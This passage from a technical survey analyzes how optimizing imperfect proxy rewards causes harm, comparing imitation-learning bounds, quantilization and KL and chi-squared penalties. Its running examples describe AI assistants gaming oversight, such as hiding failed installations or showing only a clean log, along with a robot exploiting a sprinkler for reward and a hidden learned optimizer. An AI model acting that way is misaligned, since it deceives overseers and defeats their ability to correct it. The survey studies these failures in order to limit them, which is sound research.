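Theorem 1 doesn't imply that utility falls without limit, since true reward is bounded, or that the agent produces the worst possible outcome. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is at least 0, and they expect an agent that deliberately minimized true reward to do far worse. The threshold applies to an average, so with V† = 0.5, an agent that earns 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest counts as catastrophic.

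The agent in the theorem knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Many real systems instead stop training early, and once deployed, they have fixed parameters and don't explicitly maximize a reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems behave as if they were maximizing one.

Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that weaker optimization can be beneficial. Assume that there are finitely many policies and outcomes. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then maximizes

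λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL divergence from the starting distribution.

A larger λ means stronger optimization. If some starting policies are sometimes better than others in the actual environment, then for any K above zero, however small, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information and a λ above zero that together give an expected true reward higher than V₀.

In the proof, the proxy is the true reward times a small number η, plus independent noise. When λ is close to zero, the noise cancels out on average, but the small contribution from the true reward shifts probability toward better policies. Expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true reward among the starting policies.

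The gain may be tiny. With two equally likely starting policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and η at 0.1, setting λ to 0.1 adds only about 0.0001 to the average of 0.5. The theorem doesn't identify the best λ, and it guarantees a gain only for some proxies. For example, optimizing a proxy built from the negative of the true reward would do harm from the start. Early stopping and a penalty for departing from a base policy are the practical counterparts of a small λ, and they also limit how useful the system can become.

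### Feedback after the agent knows its options

The attainability factor arises because the designer has to convey her preferences before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. If the agent in the toy case first learns which of the 1,000 groups is attainable and then asks about that group, the designer no longer has to plan for the others, and the minimum falls from 2,330 bits to 2.33. She could name the first safe outcome in the group with about 8 bits on average.

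Marklund and colleagues therefore see continually learning preferences as a promising alternative to weaker optimization. The designer can respond to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the environment may contain evidence of what the designer wants. They leave the question of when this would prevent catastrophe to future work.

Which questions a learning method asks may matter more than how many it asks. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers two possible reward functions that differ only in a set of hard cases. When feedback is imperfect and informative questions are limited, no learning method can guarantee good performance under both, even if it adapts its questions to earlier answers. This limit no longer holds if the method can direct its questions to the hard cases.

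In the office example, this means the assistant would have to recognize which plans to ask about and describe them accurately, and the overseer would have to judge them correctly. If the assistant shows her only the clean log, her answer will repeat the original mistake.

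## How does imitation limit harm relative to the demonstrator?

An assistant that copies the office's overseer hides failed installations about as rarely as she does. Guarantees for imitation therefore compare the system with its demonstrator rather than with the best available policy.

In behavior cloning, the simplest imitation method, the system learns from demonstrations to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation, and then acts on its predictions.

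### Errors that compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic guarantee. A task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where cost means lost true utility. In the situations the demonstrator reaches, the imitator chooses a different action a fraction ε of the time. Then, on average,

total cost of the imitator ≤ total cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

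For a simple proof, suppose that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and let ε_t be the imitator's error rate at step t. Until its first error, the imitator meets the same situations as the demonstrator, so the probability that the first error comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the imitator may meet situations the demonstrator never met. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The extra cost is therefore at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which equals T²ε because ε is the average of the ε_t.

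With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10 out of a possible 100. The imitator can reach this limit if it makes all its errors at the first step, where it would err 10% of the time and lose 100 each time. If it is equally likely to err at every step, the limit is about 5. For a task of 1,000 steps, the same error rate gives a limit of 1,000, which is the highest possible loss, so the limit offers no protection.

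Errors can grow this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. During training, the previous item is always correct. In use, the system relies on its own last prediction, so one mistake leads to others. With a training error rate of 0.001, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 items, whereas the training error rate would suggest 0.1.

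### Showing the imitator how to recover

Demonstrations by a competent person rarely show how to recover from a mistake. If the office's overseer never installs drivers in the wrong order, her logs contain no example of fixing that mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples. It trains an imitator on ordinary demonstrations and lets the imitator act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the imitator reached with the action she would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the data, trains a new imitator on all of it, and repeats.

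The method improves the bound because it controls the error rate in the situations that the imitator reaches. Let ε now be that error rate, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. The extra cost is then at most uTε. The proof compares runs in which the imitator acts for the first k steps and the demonstrator finishes the task. Raising k by one changes who acts at a single step, which adds cost only if the two would act differently there, and then at most u. The T changes from k = 0 to k = T together add at most uTε.

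If a mistake adds at most u = 3 to the harm when the demonstrator can step in, the limit for T = 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 falls from 10 to 0.3. But u can be as large as T, in which case the limit stays at 10. Installing drivers in the wrong order has a small u because the demonstrator can reinstall them, while deleting the only copy of a file has a large one.

Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds of DAgger training, at least one of the imitators has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error rate that any single policy could achieve across the situations the imitators visited. The result assumes unlimited data in each round, and a separate theorem covers finite samples.

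The method has a drawback where mistakes are dangerous, because the imitator has to act while it still makes them. Ross and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator can keep control part of the time in early rounds, but an office would still want to run those rounds on machines it could accept losing.

### Why longer tasks need not be harder

Language models imitate text thousands of tokens long, even though the bound T²ε grows with the square of the task's length. This is partly because of how developers train them. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that with a suitable training objective, imitation may not get worse as tasks get longer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses this result.

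The objective is log loss, which developers already use to train language models on text. At each step, the loss is the negative log of the probability the imitator gives to the demonstrator's action. Adding these losses over a demonstration gives the negative log of the probability that the imitator would make all the same choices. So if the total loss averages L nats per demonstration, and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator departs from the demonstrator at least once with a probability of at most 1 − e^(−L), which is less than L. On average, the imitator therefore causes more harm than the demonstrator by at most L times the highest possible total harm.

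For a given error rate ε, the worst case is still T²ε. Log loss changes the amount of data needed, because a longer demonstration also contains more examples. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare results for tasks whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. To come within g of the reward of a demonstrator who never varies, Foster and colleagues' method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to (ln N)/g, where N is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates and g = 0.01, that is about 1,400 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000. The candidates must include the demonstrator's policy. If the imitator needs a separate rule for every step, N grows with the length of the task, and the advantage shrinks.

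Imitation takes more demonstrations when the demonstrator varies her behavior. The number needed is then proportional to σ²(ln N)/g², where σ² is the variance of her total reward. If her total reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same example requires about 5,500 demonstrations. Li, Zhou and Zhang prove that even an imitator that can practice in the environment, without seeing rewards, needs a number of demonstrations proportional to σ²/g² in the worst case. Practice can still help, because the number their method needs depends on how many candidate rewards there are instead of how many candidate policies, and there may be far fewer rewards.

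### Copied mistakes and sought-out mistakes

In the earlier example of the peculiar answer, a perfect imitator of the training data loses about 0.001 points on average because of that answer, while a system that maximizes the reward model's score loses about 1,001. An imitator's expected loss averages over everything it might do, so a rare disaster is weighted by its small probability. If the imitator gives the peculiar answer ten times too often, it loses about 0.01 instead of 0.001. A maximizer's loss depends only on the highest-scoring answer, and the search for that answer favors whatever the overseer overrates most.

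Imitation can still make more mistakes than maximizing approval. Suppose the overseer forgets to back up one machine in 200 but would mark down any log that showed a missing backup. A perfect copy of her also forgets one in 200, while an assistant that maximizes her approval never does. But the copy does better when hiding error messages would win her approval, because she doesn't hide them herself. Imitation is safer when the flaws in her judgment are worse than those in her conduct, and a stronger optimizer is more likely to find the flaws in her judgment.

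Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, makes a similar distinction in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He thinks maximizing approval suits weak systems that are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits powerful systems that can reproduce human behavior. But real systems are likely to be strong in some ways and weak in others, so a system may be able to manipulate people before it can imitate them.

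Even if an imitator makes a mistake no more often per decision than the demonstrator, it will make more of them in total if it makes more decisions. A person who makes a mistake once in a million decisions may never make it in her career. Imitators with the same error rate that make a billion decisions between them will make it about a thousand times, and if they all run the same model, they may make it in the same circumstances.

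### Bad demonstrators and unlimited harm

None of these bounds depends on how much harm the demonstrator does. If the office's previous administrator read the staff's mail every Friday, a perfect imitator does the same, and its extra harm relative to the administrator is zero.

The bounds also assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Suppose an imitator behaves differently from its demonstrator in one case out of 1,000, and the worst possible outcome is a loss of 1 million units of utility. The expected extra loss can then be as high as 1,000 units. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large at any nonzero error rate. Imitation alone therefore does not rule out the strongest of the three claims about loss, that true utility falls below any given number.

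Limiting the number of mistakes leaves the same gap. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) studies a system that must keep producing new valid strings and sees one valid example after each attempt. The algorithm gives every candidate definition of validity a weight and produces the string whose supporting definitions have the most total weight. Each mistake doubles the true definition's weight, but the total weight never grows. With a million candidates, the algorithm can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs, but the theorem doesn't limit how harmful each one can be.

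When a careful person acts, disasters are very unlikely, and a good safety guarantee would keep them very unlikely when an imitator acts in her place. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) try to prove such a guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* for the cautious imitator described earlier, which asks the demonstrator for help more often when its plausible models of her disagree. Their setting has no restarts, whereas most theory assumes that a task repeats many times from the beginning. That assumption suits a driving system that gets a new car after every crash, but not one that has only a single car.

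The imitator treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at least as high. Let w be the imitator's initial weight on the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy always remains plausible. As long as it does, the imitator never causes an event that the demonstrator would never cause.

Events that the demonstrator rarely causes are harder to control, because the imitator can either choose an action itself or ask the demonstrator, who may then choose it. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the action can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator alone. With θ = 0.1 at each of 100 steps, a sequence of actions could become almost 14,000 times as likely. Requests for help become rarer over time, which limits this effect. According to the paper's Theorem 5, an event's probability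 under the imitator goes to zero as its probability under the demonstrator does, apart from the α/w chance that the plausible set loses the true policy.

The theorem's rate is extremely weak, though. With two possible actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the limit on an event's probability under the imitator falls below 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−7,000,000). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the theorem relevant even when there is no bound on how bad events can be. This is true for the probability of a disaster but not for its expected harm. If the demonstrator causes an event of harm h with probability 1/h, the expected harm is 1, but the theorem's limit on the imitator's expected harm is roughly proportional to h/(ln h)³, which grows without bound as h increases.

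In a simulation, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. It stood in for a travel agent whose three fussy clients would leave if their restaurant recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, and a client made a request in roughly 12,300 of them. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

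The half million models included the true policy, an assumption that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic for many real uses. They think a model close enough to the demonstrator might also keep bad events unlikely, but they have not proved it. Developers would also need to estimate w to choose α, and the paper offers no general method for doing so.

### Could a good imitator have goals of its own?

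A system might predict human decisions well by learning to plan as people do. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a post on an AI alignment forum, argues that this is likely because people's decisions come partly from planning, and a flexible system that favors simple explanations should discover the process behind them. Such a system would contain an optimizer even though its developers trained it only to copy. If its learned goal differed slightly from the demonstrator's, it might act like the demonstrator in every training situation but differently elsewhere.

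In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject this argument and five others like it. They point out that training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts extinction needs to justify every step that would lead to it.

That reply assigns the burden of proof sensibly, but it concerns extinction, and an imitator can do a lot of harm short of that. A low error rate on past demonstrations isn't enough to rule out such harm, because it doesn't measure how the imitator behaves in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

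### When exact copying is impossible

The error rate in the classic bound is how often the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, which makes sense for typed commands. But an imitator that steers a car will almost never choose exactly the demonstrator's angle. It would be counted as wrong at almost every step, which makes the bound useless, so developers have to measure the size of the errors instead.

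Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if an error grows by 10% per step, an initial error of 0.001 reaches almost 14 after 100 steps. Their analysis bounds the costs, so the total can't grow forever, but the training error must be exponentially small to keep the imitator close to the demonstrator.

This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of any single push dies out quickly. In the proof, the imitator's data fit two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's policy is stable in its own world and unstable in the other. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies well enough makes one of the two worlds unstable. Doing nothing would be stable in both but would copy neither demonstrator. In a simulation of a system built this way, sending no control signals eventually gave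 smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

An imitator can avoid the problem by committing to a short sequence of actions before observing the situation again, so that its reactions don't amplify small errors. In the simulation, sequences of four or eight actions reduced the error. A policy whose randomness depends on the situation can also help, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error. The theorem doesn't apply to language models, which choose from a finite list of tokens.

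An imitator may also lack the demonstrator's abilities. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano grants that a system that copies its user has a great advantage, because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". He then describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds, but whose pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

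By most measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though the person wants it to stack slowly. The KL divergence from the person is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, for a robot that always fails, but it is infinite for a robot that stacks slowly, because the person never does.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give real examples of the same problem, such as self-driving cars that can't recognize a hand gesture and humanoid robots whose bodies don't match a person's. They prove a bound for an algorithm that knows how the environment works and picks the available policy whose behavior is closest to the demonstrator's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, its value falls short of hers by at most

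3D/(1 − γ) + a term that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows,

where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities of each situation and action, for the closest available policy. More data can't reduce the first term. If we treat each attempt to stack the blocks as a single choice, D is 1.9 for a robot that always fails and 2 for one that stacks slowly. The bound is then 5.7, although the loss can't exceed 1, and the algorithm still prefers to fail.

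When some mistakes are unavoidable, the imitator needs to learn which ones matter. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues let it practice, using a learned reward that distinguishes its behavior from the demonstrator's. They recommend starting some practice runs in situations that good policies within the imitator's abilities would reach, because a robot gains little from practicing the second half of a backflip if it can never complete the first half. Christiano also considers maximization a sensible fallback, but a system that maximizes is again searching for errors in whatever reward it uses.

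*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the person adapt to the machine. The person always completes the task but tries to do it as the machine would. The machine tries to act like the person, and a second AI system, the evaluator, tries to tell them apart. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly, which gives the robot a success it can copy. Only the person optimizes for results in the world.

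The method works only for tasks that the person and the machine can do in the same way. Christiano notes that if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine can't learn to move at all. The evaluator is another weak point, because it is a learned model and the machine is searching for outputs that it misclassifies as the person's. Continued training should correct some of these errors, and the person's successful examples give the evaluator a better basis for comparison than an abstract rating scale.

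### What a perfect copy gives up

An imitator's regret is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best available policy plus the imitator's shortfall from the demonstrator. Better imitation reduces only the second shortfall, so even a perfect copy does no better than the demonstrator. If new tools make much better policies possible and the demonstrator doesn't use them, the copy's regret grows while its utility stays the same.

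Some methods aim to match a demonstrator's results without copying her choices. Suppose a system sees questions with good answers and has to answer new questions. A math problem may have millions of correct solutions, and the wording a person chooses may follow no simple rule. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that maximizing the probability of the demonstrated answers can fail in such cases, even when the rule for what makes an answer correct is simple.

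Their own method starts with a list of M candidate reward functions, each with values between 0 and 1. If the demonstrator's average reward is Δ below the best possible, then after m demonstrations the learner's average reward is below hers by at most about

√(Δ (ln M)/m) + (ln M)/m.

With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, imitation adds at most about 0.001 to the regret of a perfect demonstrator and 0.013 to that of one who falls short by 0.1. In the second case, the total regret is at most about 0.113, of which 0.1 comes from the demonstrator.

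This method gives up some of the protection that copying provides. A close copy of the demonstrator does about as well as she does under every bounded reward, including ones nobody has thought of. The guarantee that Joshi and colleagues prove holds only if the true reward is one of the candidate rewards. If every candidate ignores whether error messages are hidden, the learner may hide them even though the demonstrator never did.

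Christiano suggests improving the demonstrator. A person could work with the help of an existing AI system, and developers could train the next system to imitate the two together. *Against mimicry* presents this as an answer to the objection that people are bad at many tasks, such as controlling a robot's joints by hand. The guarantee then limits the new system's harm relative to the person and her AI helper together, so the system also copies any harmful habit of the helper that she fails to notice.

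## Can a system beat the demonstrator and keep a limit on harm?

A perfect imitator does no better than its demonstrator, while a maximizer may do far better or far worse. Quantilization is a compromise between them. The system uses the proxy reward to rank the actions its demonstrator might take, then picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

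Suppose q is 0.01. The office's assistant considers the commands the overseer might type and keeps the best-scoring ones until their probabilities add up to 1%. It then samples from those, in proportion to how often she would type them. The commands it keeps become 100 times as likely as before, and all others get probability zero. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. So if c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

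Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)c(a),

where π₀ is the demonstrator's policy. If her expected harm is 0.001, the assistant's is at most 0.1. The proof doesn't involve the proxy, so the limit holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful actions first. Unlike the cloning bounds, it also doesn't require a worst possible outcome.

To see how small q should be, suppose true utility is usefulness minus harm, and the proxy measures usefulness exactly but ignores harm. Under the overseer's policy, usefulness follows a standard normal distribution and harm averages 0.001.

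| Fraction kept | Average usefulness | Expected harm, at most | True utility, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Usefulness grows slowly as q shrinks, but the limit on harm grows in proportion to 1/q. The best guarantee, about 2.7, comes from keeping the top 0.3% (q = 0.003). If the overseer did ten times as much harm, the system would need a larger q.

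Quantilization has the highest expected proxy reward of any method that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the demonstrator's for every possible harm function. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the demonstrator does, it would break the limit if only that action were harmful. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within this limit by raising the top-scoring actions to the maximum allowed probability. A commenter in the forum thread *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since KL penalties also keep a policy close to a safe one.

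The same commenter suggests best-of-n sampling as a simpler method that is almost as good. It can return an action only if that action appears among the n draws, which has a probability of at most n times the action's base probability. Expected harm therefore rises by at most a factor of n. Taking the best of 100 draws has the same limit on harm as sampling from the top 1%, but its average usefulness is 2.51 instead of 2.67.

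One objection to systems that settle for a good enough result is that they might reach that result by building a maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if the demonstrator would almost never build one. If she would hand her work to a maximizer once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000.

### Costly demonstrators and repeated choices

The limit is useful only if the base policy's expected harm is small. If the assistant learned its base policy by imitation, it must also model the overseer's rare actions well. A 1% quantilizer built on the earlier imitator, which wipes the backups once in 1,000 times, may wipe them 10% of the time.

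MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, suppose half of a demonstrator's actions gain 100 and the other half lose 100, so she breaks even. Her expected harm, counting only losses, is 50. If the proxy happens to favor losing actions, a quantilizer can lose 100 every time without violating its limit, because the limit is based on her harm and doesn't preserve the gains that offset it.

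Repeated choices are a further problem because harm can depend on how they combine. If the choices are independent and their harms add up, the factor 1/q also applies to the total. But suppose the overseer sets each of 20 on/off options on a server by flipping a coin, and one of the roughly one million combinations exposes everyone's files. An assistant that always picks the better-scoring setting for each option makes no setting more than twice as likely as the overseer did, yet it may produce the dangerous combination every time.

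The assistant can instead quantilize over whole plans, but this makes it much less useful. Suppose a day's work consists of 100 independent commands, each with standard normal usefulness. Choosing each command from its top 1% gives a total usefulness of about 267, but makes some sequences 10²⁰⁰ times as likely. Choosing from the top 1% of whole days makes no sequence more than 100 times as likely, but gives a total of only about 27.

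### The chi-squared limit

A cap on the density ratio treats every outcome alike. The chi-squared divergence instead averages over outcomes, so it allows a large ratio on a sufficiently rare one. Let w be the density ratio π/π₀, and let E₀ and Var₀ be the average and variance under the base policy. Then

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E₀[(w − 1)²].

The chi-squared divergence equals C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the average density ratio used earlier to measure coverage. For a 1% quantilizer, it is 99.

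The new policy's expected harm is E₀[w·c], since w converts the old probabilities into the new ones. The average of w − 1 under the base policy is zero, so subtracting a constant from c changes nothing in the next step:

E_π[c] − E₀[c] = E₀[(w − 1)(c − E₀[c])] ≤ √(χ² · Var₀(c)).

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds decreases as well as increases, so c can be true utility, with both gains and losses. Utility has a standard deviation of 100 for the demonstrator who gains or loses 100, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 from hers can't average below −10.

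This limit also works for some heavy-tailed harms that a KL penalty can't control. Suppose harm exceeds u with probability u^(−3) under the base policy, for u ≥ 1. The earlier construction raised the average of a quantity with this distribution by 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. But the quantity's variance is 0.75, so raising its average by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The policy in that construction has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, because chi-squared divergence grows with the density ratio itself, not just with its logarithm.

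The variance must be finite, however. If harm exceeds t with probability t^(−a), raising that probability to k/t produces a chi-squared divergence of about k²·t^(a − 2). As t increases, this divergence grows if a is above 2, where the variance is finite, but shrinks to zero if a is between 1 and 2. With a = 1.5, k = 10 and t = 10¹⁰, expected harm rises by about 30 with a divergence of only 0.001. A cap on the density ratio would still limit expected harm, because the mean is finite.

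Developers can't easily check the variance, because an event as rare as the peculiar answer can account for nearly all of it and never appear in their sample. The guarantee therefore depends on having independent reasons to trust the base policy in rare cases.

### Using the proxy's correlation with true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same inequality to the error in the proxy. Let r be the proxy's correlation with true reward under the base policy, which their definition requires to be positive. Let G be the new policy's gain in average true reward per step over the base policy, and Ĝ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 is

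G ≥ (1/r) · [Ĝ − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action. The new policy must not do anything the base policy never does.

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the chi-squared limit, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). That average equals Ĝ − rG, so rearranging the inequality gives the theorem.

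For example, with r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations. A weaker correlation makes a positive guarantee much harder to get, even though the bound divides by r. No policy can have a proxy gain above √χ². To guarantee any improvement, the gain must exceed 44% of that maximum when r = 0.9, 87% when r = 0.5, and 99.5% when r = 0.1.

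El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction showed that a high correlation alone guarantees nothing. Keeping only the top fraction α gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/α − 1, so the penalty in the theorem grows without limit as α approaches zero.

Training can maximize the right-hand side of the theorem, which is zero for the base policy. A perfect optimizer would therefore never choose a policy with lower true reward than the base policy, but it may not find a better one either. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy raises both rewards but the guarantee is not positive for any policy.

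Their construction for r = 0.5 can be applied to the office. The network is down a third of the time, and then the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1 whatever the assistant does. Otherwise, the assistant can install software carefully, for a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, or carelessly, for a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0. The base policy is careful in half of those cases. Always being careful raises average true reward by 0.67, but the theorem guarantees only that it won't fall by more than 0.49. Part of the proxy's variation comes from outages, which the assistant can't influence, and the theorem can't separate that from variation the assistant could exploit.

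The theorem also fails if developers compare only action probabilities. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving a good situation, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their choices there is only about 0.004 nats, yet with a discount factor of 0.99 the new policy spends a third less time in the good situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, some environment contains a policy that improves the penalized objective but lowers true reward. The choice of comparison matters less for language models that write a single answer, because comparing their action probabilities is equivalent to comparing outcomes.

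### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in traffic control and four other environments. In a simulated pandemic, a policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy ignored political costs. In another, a policy gave insulin to simulated patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the drug's price. In a third, a language model learned from a small reward model, while a larger one stood in for true reward. In the last, a grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The table shows median true reward over five runs, with traffic and insulin scores in thousands.

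| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

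Training with the chi-squared penalty improved on the base policy in every task. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about 11%. For the language model, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

The table reports each penalty at its best strength, and finding that strength requires the true reward, so a developer should expect worse results in practice. The penalty is also an estimate. A second neural network learns to distinguish the new policy's behavior from the base policy's, and the training program computes the divergence from that network's output. Errors in the network can undermine the theorem's guarantee.

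### Chi-squared penalties for language models

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies the penalty for models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons. If rewards lie between 0 and R and β sets the strength of the penalty, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy multiply an answer's probability by as much as e^(R/β), while a chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β.

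In the example of the peculiar answer, the policy gave that answer more than 99% of the time under a KL penalty with β = 0.05. If the penalty is instead β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the answer's probability rises from one in a million to about 21 in a million, and the office loses 0.02 points. The policy responds to small differences in score in almost the same way under both penalties, so the extra protection applies mainly to answers with unusually high scores.

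The χPO algorithm modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the logarithm of an answer's density ratio as the answer's reward, up to a constant. χPO adds the ratio itself to the logarithm. Making an answer 1,000 times as likely then implies a reward of about 1,007β instead of 6.9β, so small differences in reward can no longer produce such a large change.

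Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers and a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. Half the time, the base policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5. It gives each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, once in 20,000 times, and a worthless fourth answer the rest of the time. About 14% of datasets contain neither rare answer, and the learned reward may then favor the one worth 0. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.054 gives that answer half the time and loses 0.25 compared with always giving the safe answer. With the same β, χPO's policy gives it about once in 2,000 times and loses less than 0.001. Doubling β would reduce the KL policy's loss to about 0.01 here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case where no β works well.

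With n comparisons, χPO's regret relative to any policy π* provably shrinks like √(C(π*)/n) if developers choose β to suit that policy, so single-policy coverage is enough. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the model being trained can represent the ideal penalized policy. The constant in the bound also grows like e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R, which is about 22,000 when R is 5.

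Developers can apply a similar penalty without further training. Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper offers an alternative to best-of-N that computes a cutoff score, rejects every answer below it, and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. Drawing more answers brings the method closer to the chi-squared-penalized policy but doesn't make that policy more extreme. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the method needs on the order of 20 draws, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the KL-penalized policy by the same technique can take hundreds of millions of draws.

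The separate setting for β also improves the worst case. Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can have regret proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The chi-squared method's regret is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, then ignoring constants and coverage, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the chi-squared method.

In tests on grade-school math problems with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers (best-of-N) was 5.6% less accurate than the base policy, while the chi-squared method was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did slightly better than the chi-squared method, but the difference was within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect that their tasks suit best-of-N because each answer is simply right or wrong. A policy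 that spreads its probability over the correct answers in the base policy's proportions has the same density ratio for all of them, and under their theory a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in such cases.

All of these methods rely on a base policy that sometimes acts well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that penalties work for language models because developers have a sufficiently good reference policy. They designed their reward-repair method for tasks without one. In those tasks, staying close to whatever reference is available would limit harm mainly by keeping performance poor.

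### What each measure guarantees

The next table compares four measures of closeness. For a series of choices, each measure has to apply to the whole series. The last column shows how high a policy's expected harm could be if developers knew only that it had the same value as the 1% quantilizer on that measure. The calculation uses the peculiar answer, which does 1,001 points of harm and has a base probability of one in a million.

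| Measure and its value for the 1% quantilizer | General limit on expected harm | Assumption about harm | Limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest density ratio, M = 100 | M times the base policy's expected harm | Never negative, finite mean under the base policy | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared divergence, K = 99 | Rises by at most √(K · variance) | Finite variance under the base policy | 10 |
| KL divergence, K = 4.6 nats | Rises by at most σ√(2K) if harm is normal with standard deviation σ; no limit if it is heavy-tailed | Light upper tail under the base policy | 380 |
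| Total variation distance, d = 0.99 | Rises by at most d times the range of possible harm | Bounded range | 990 |

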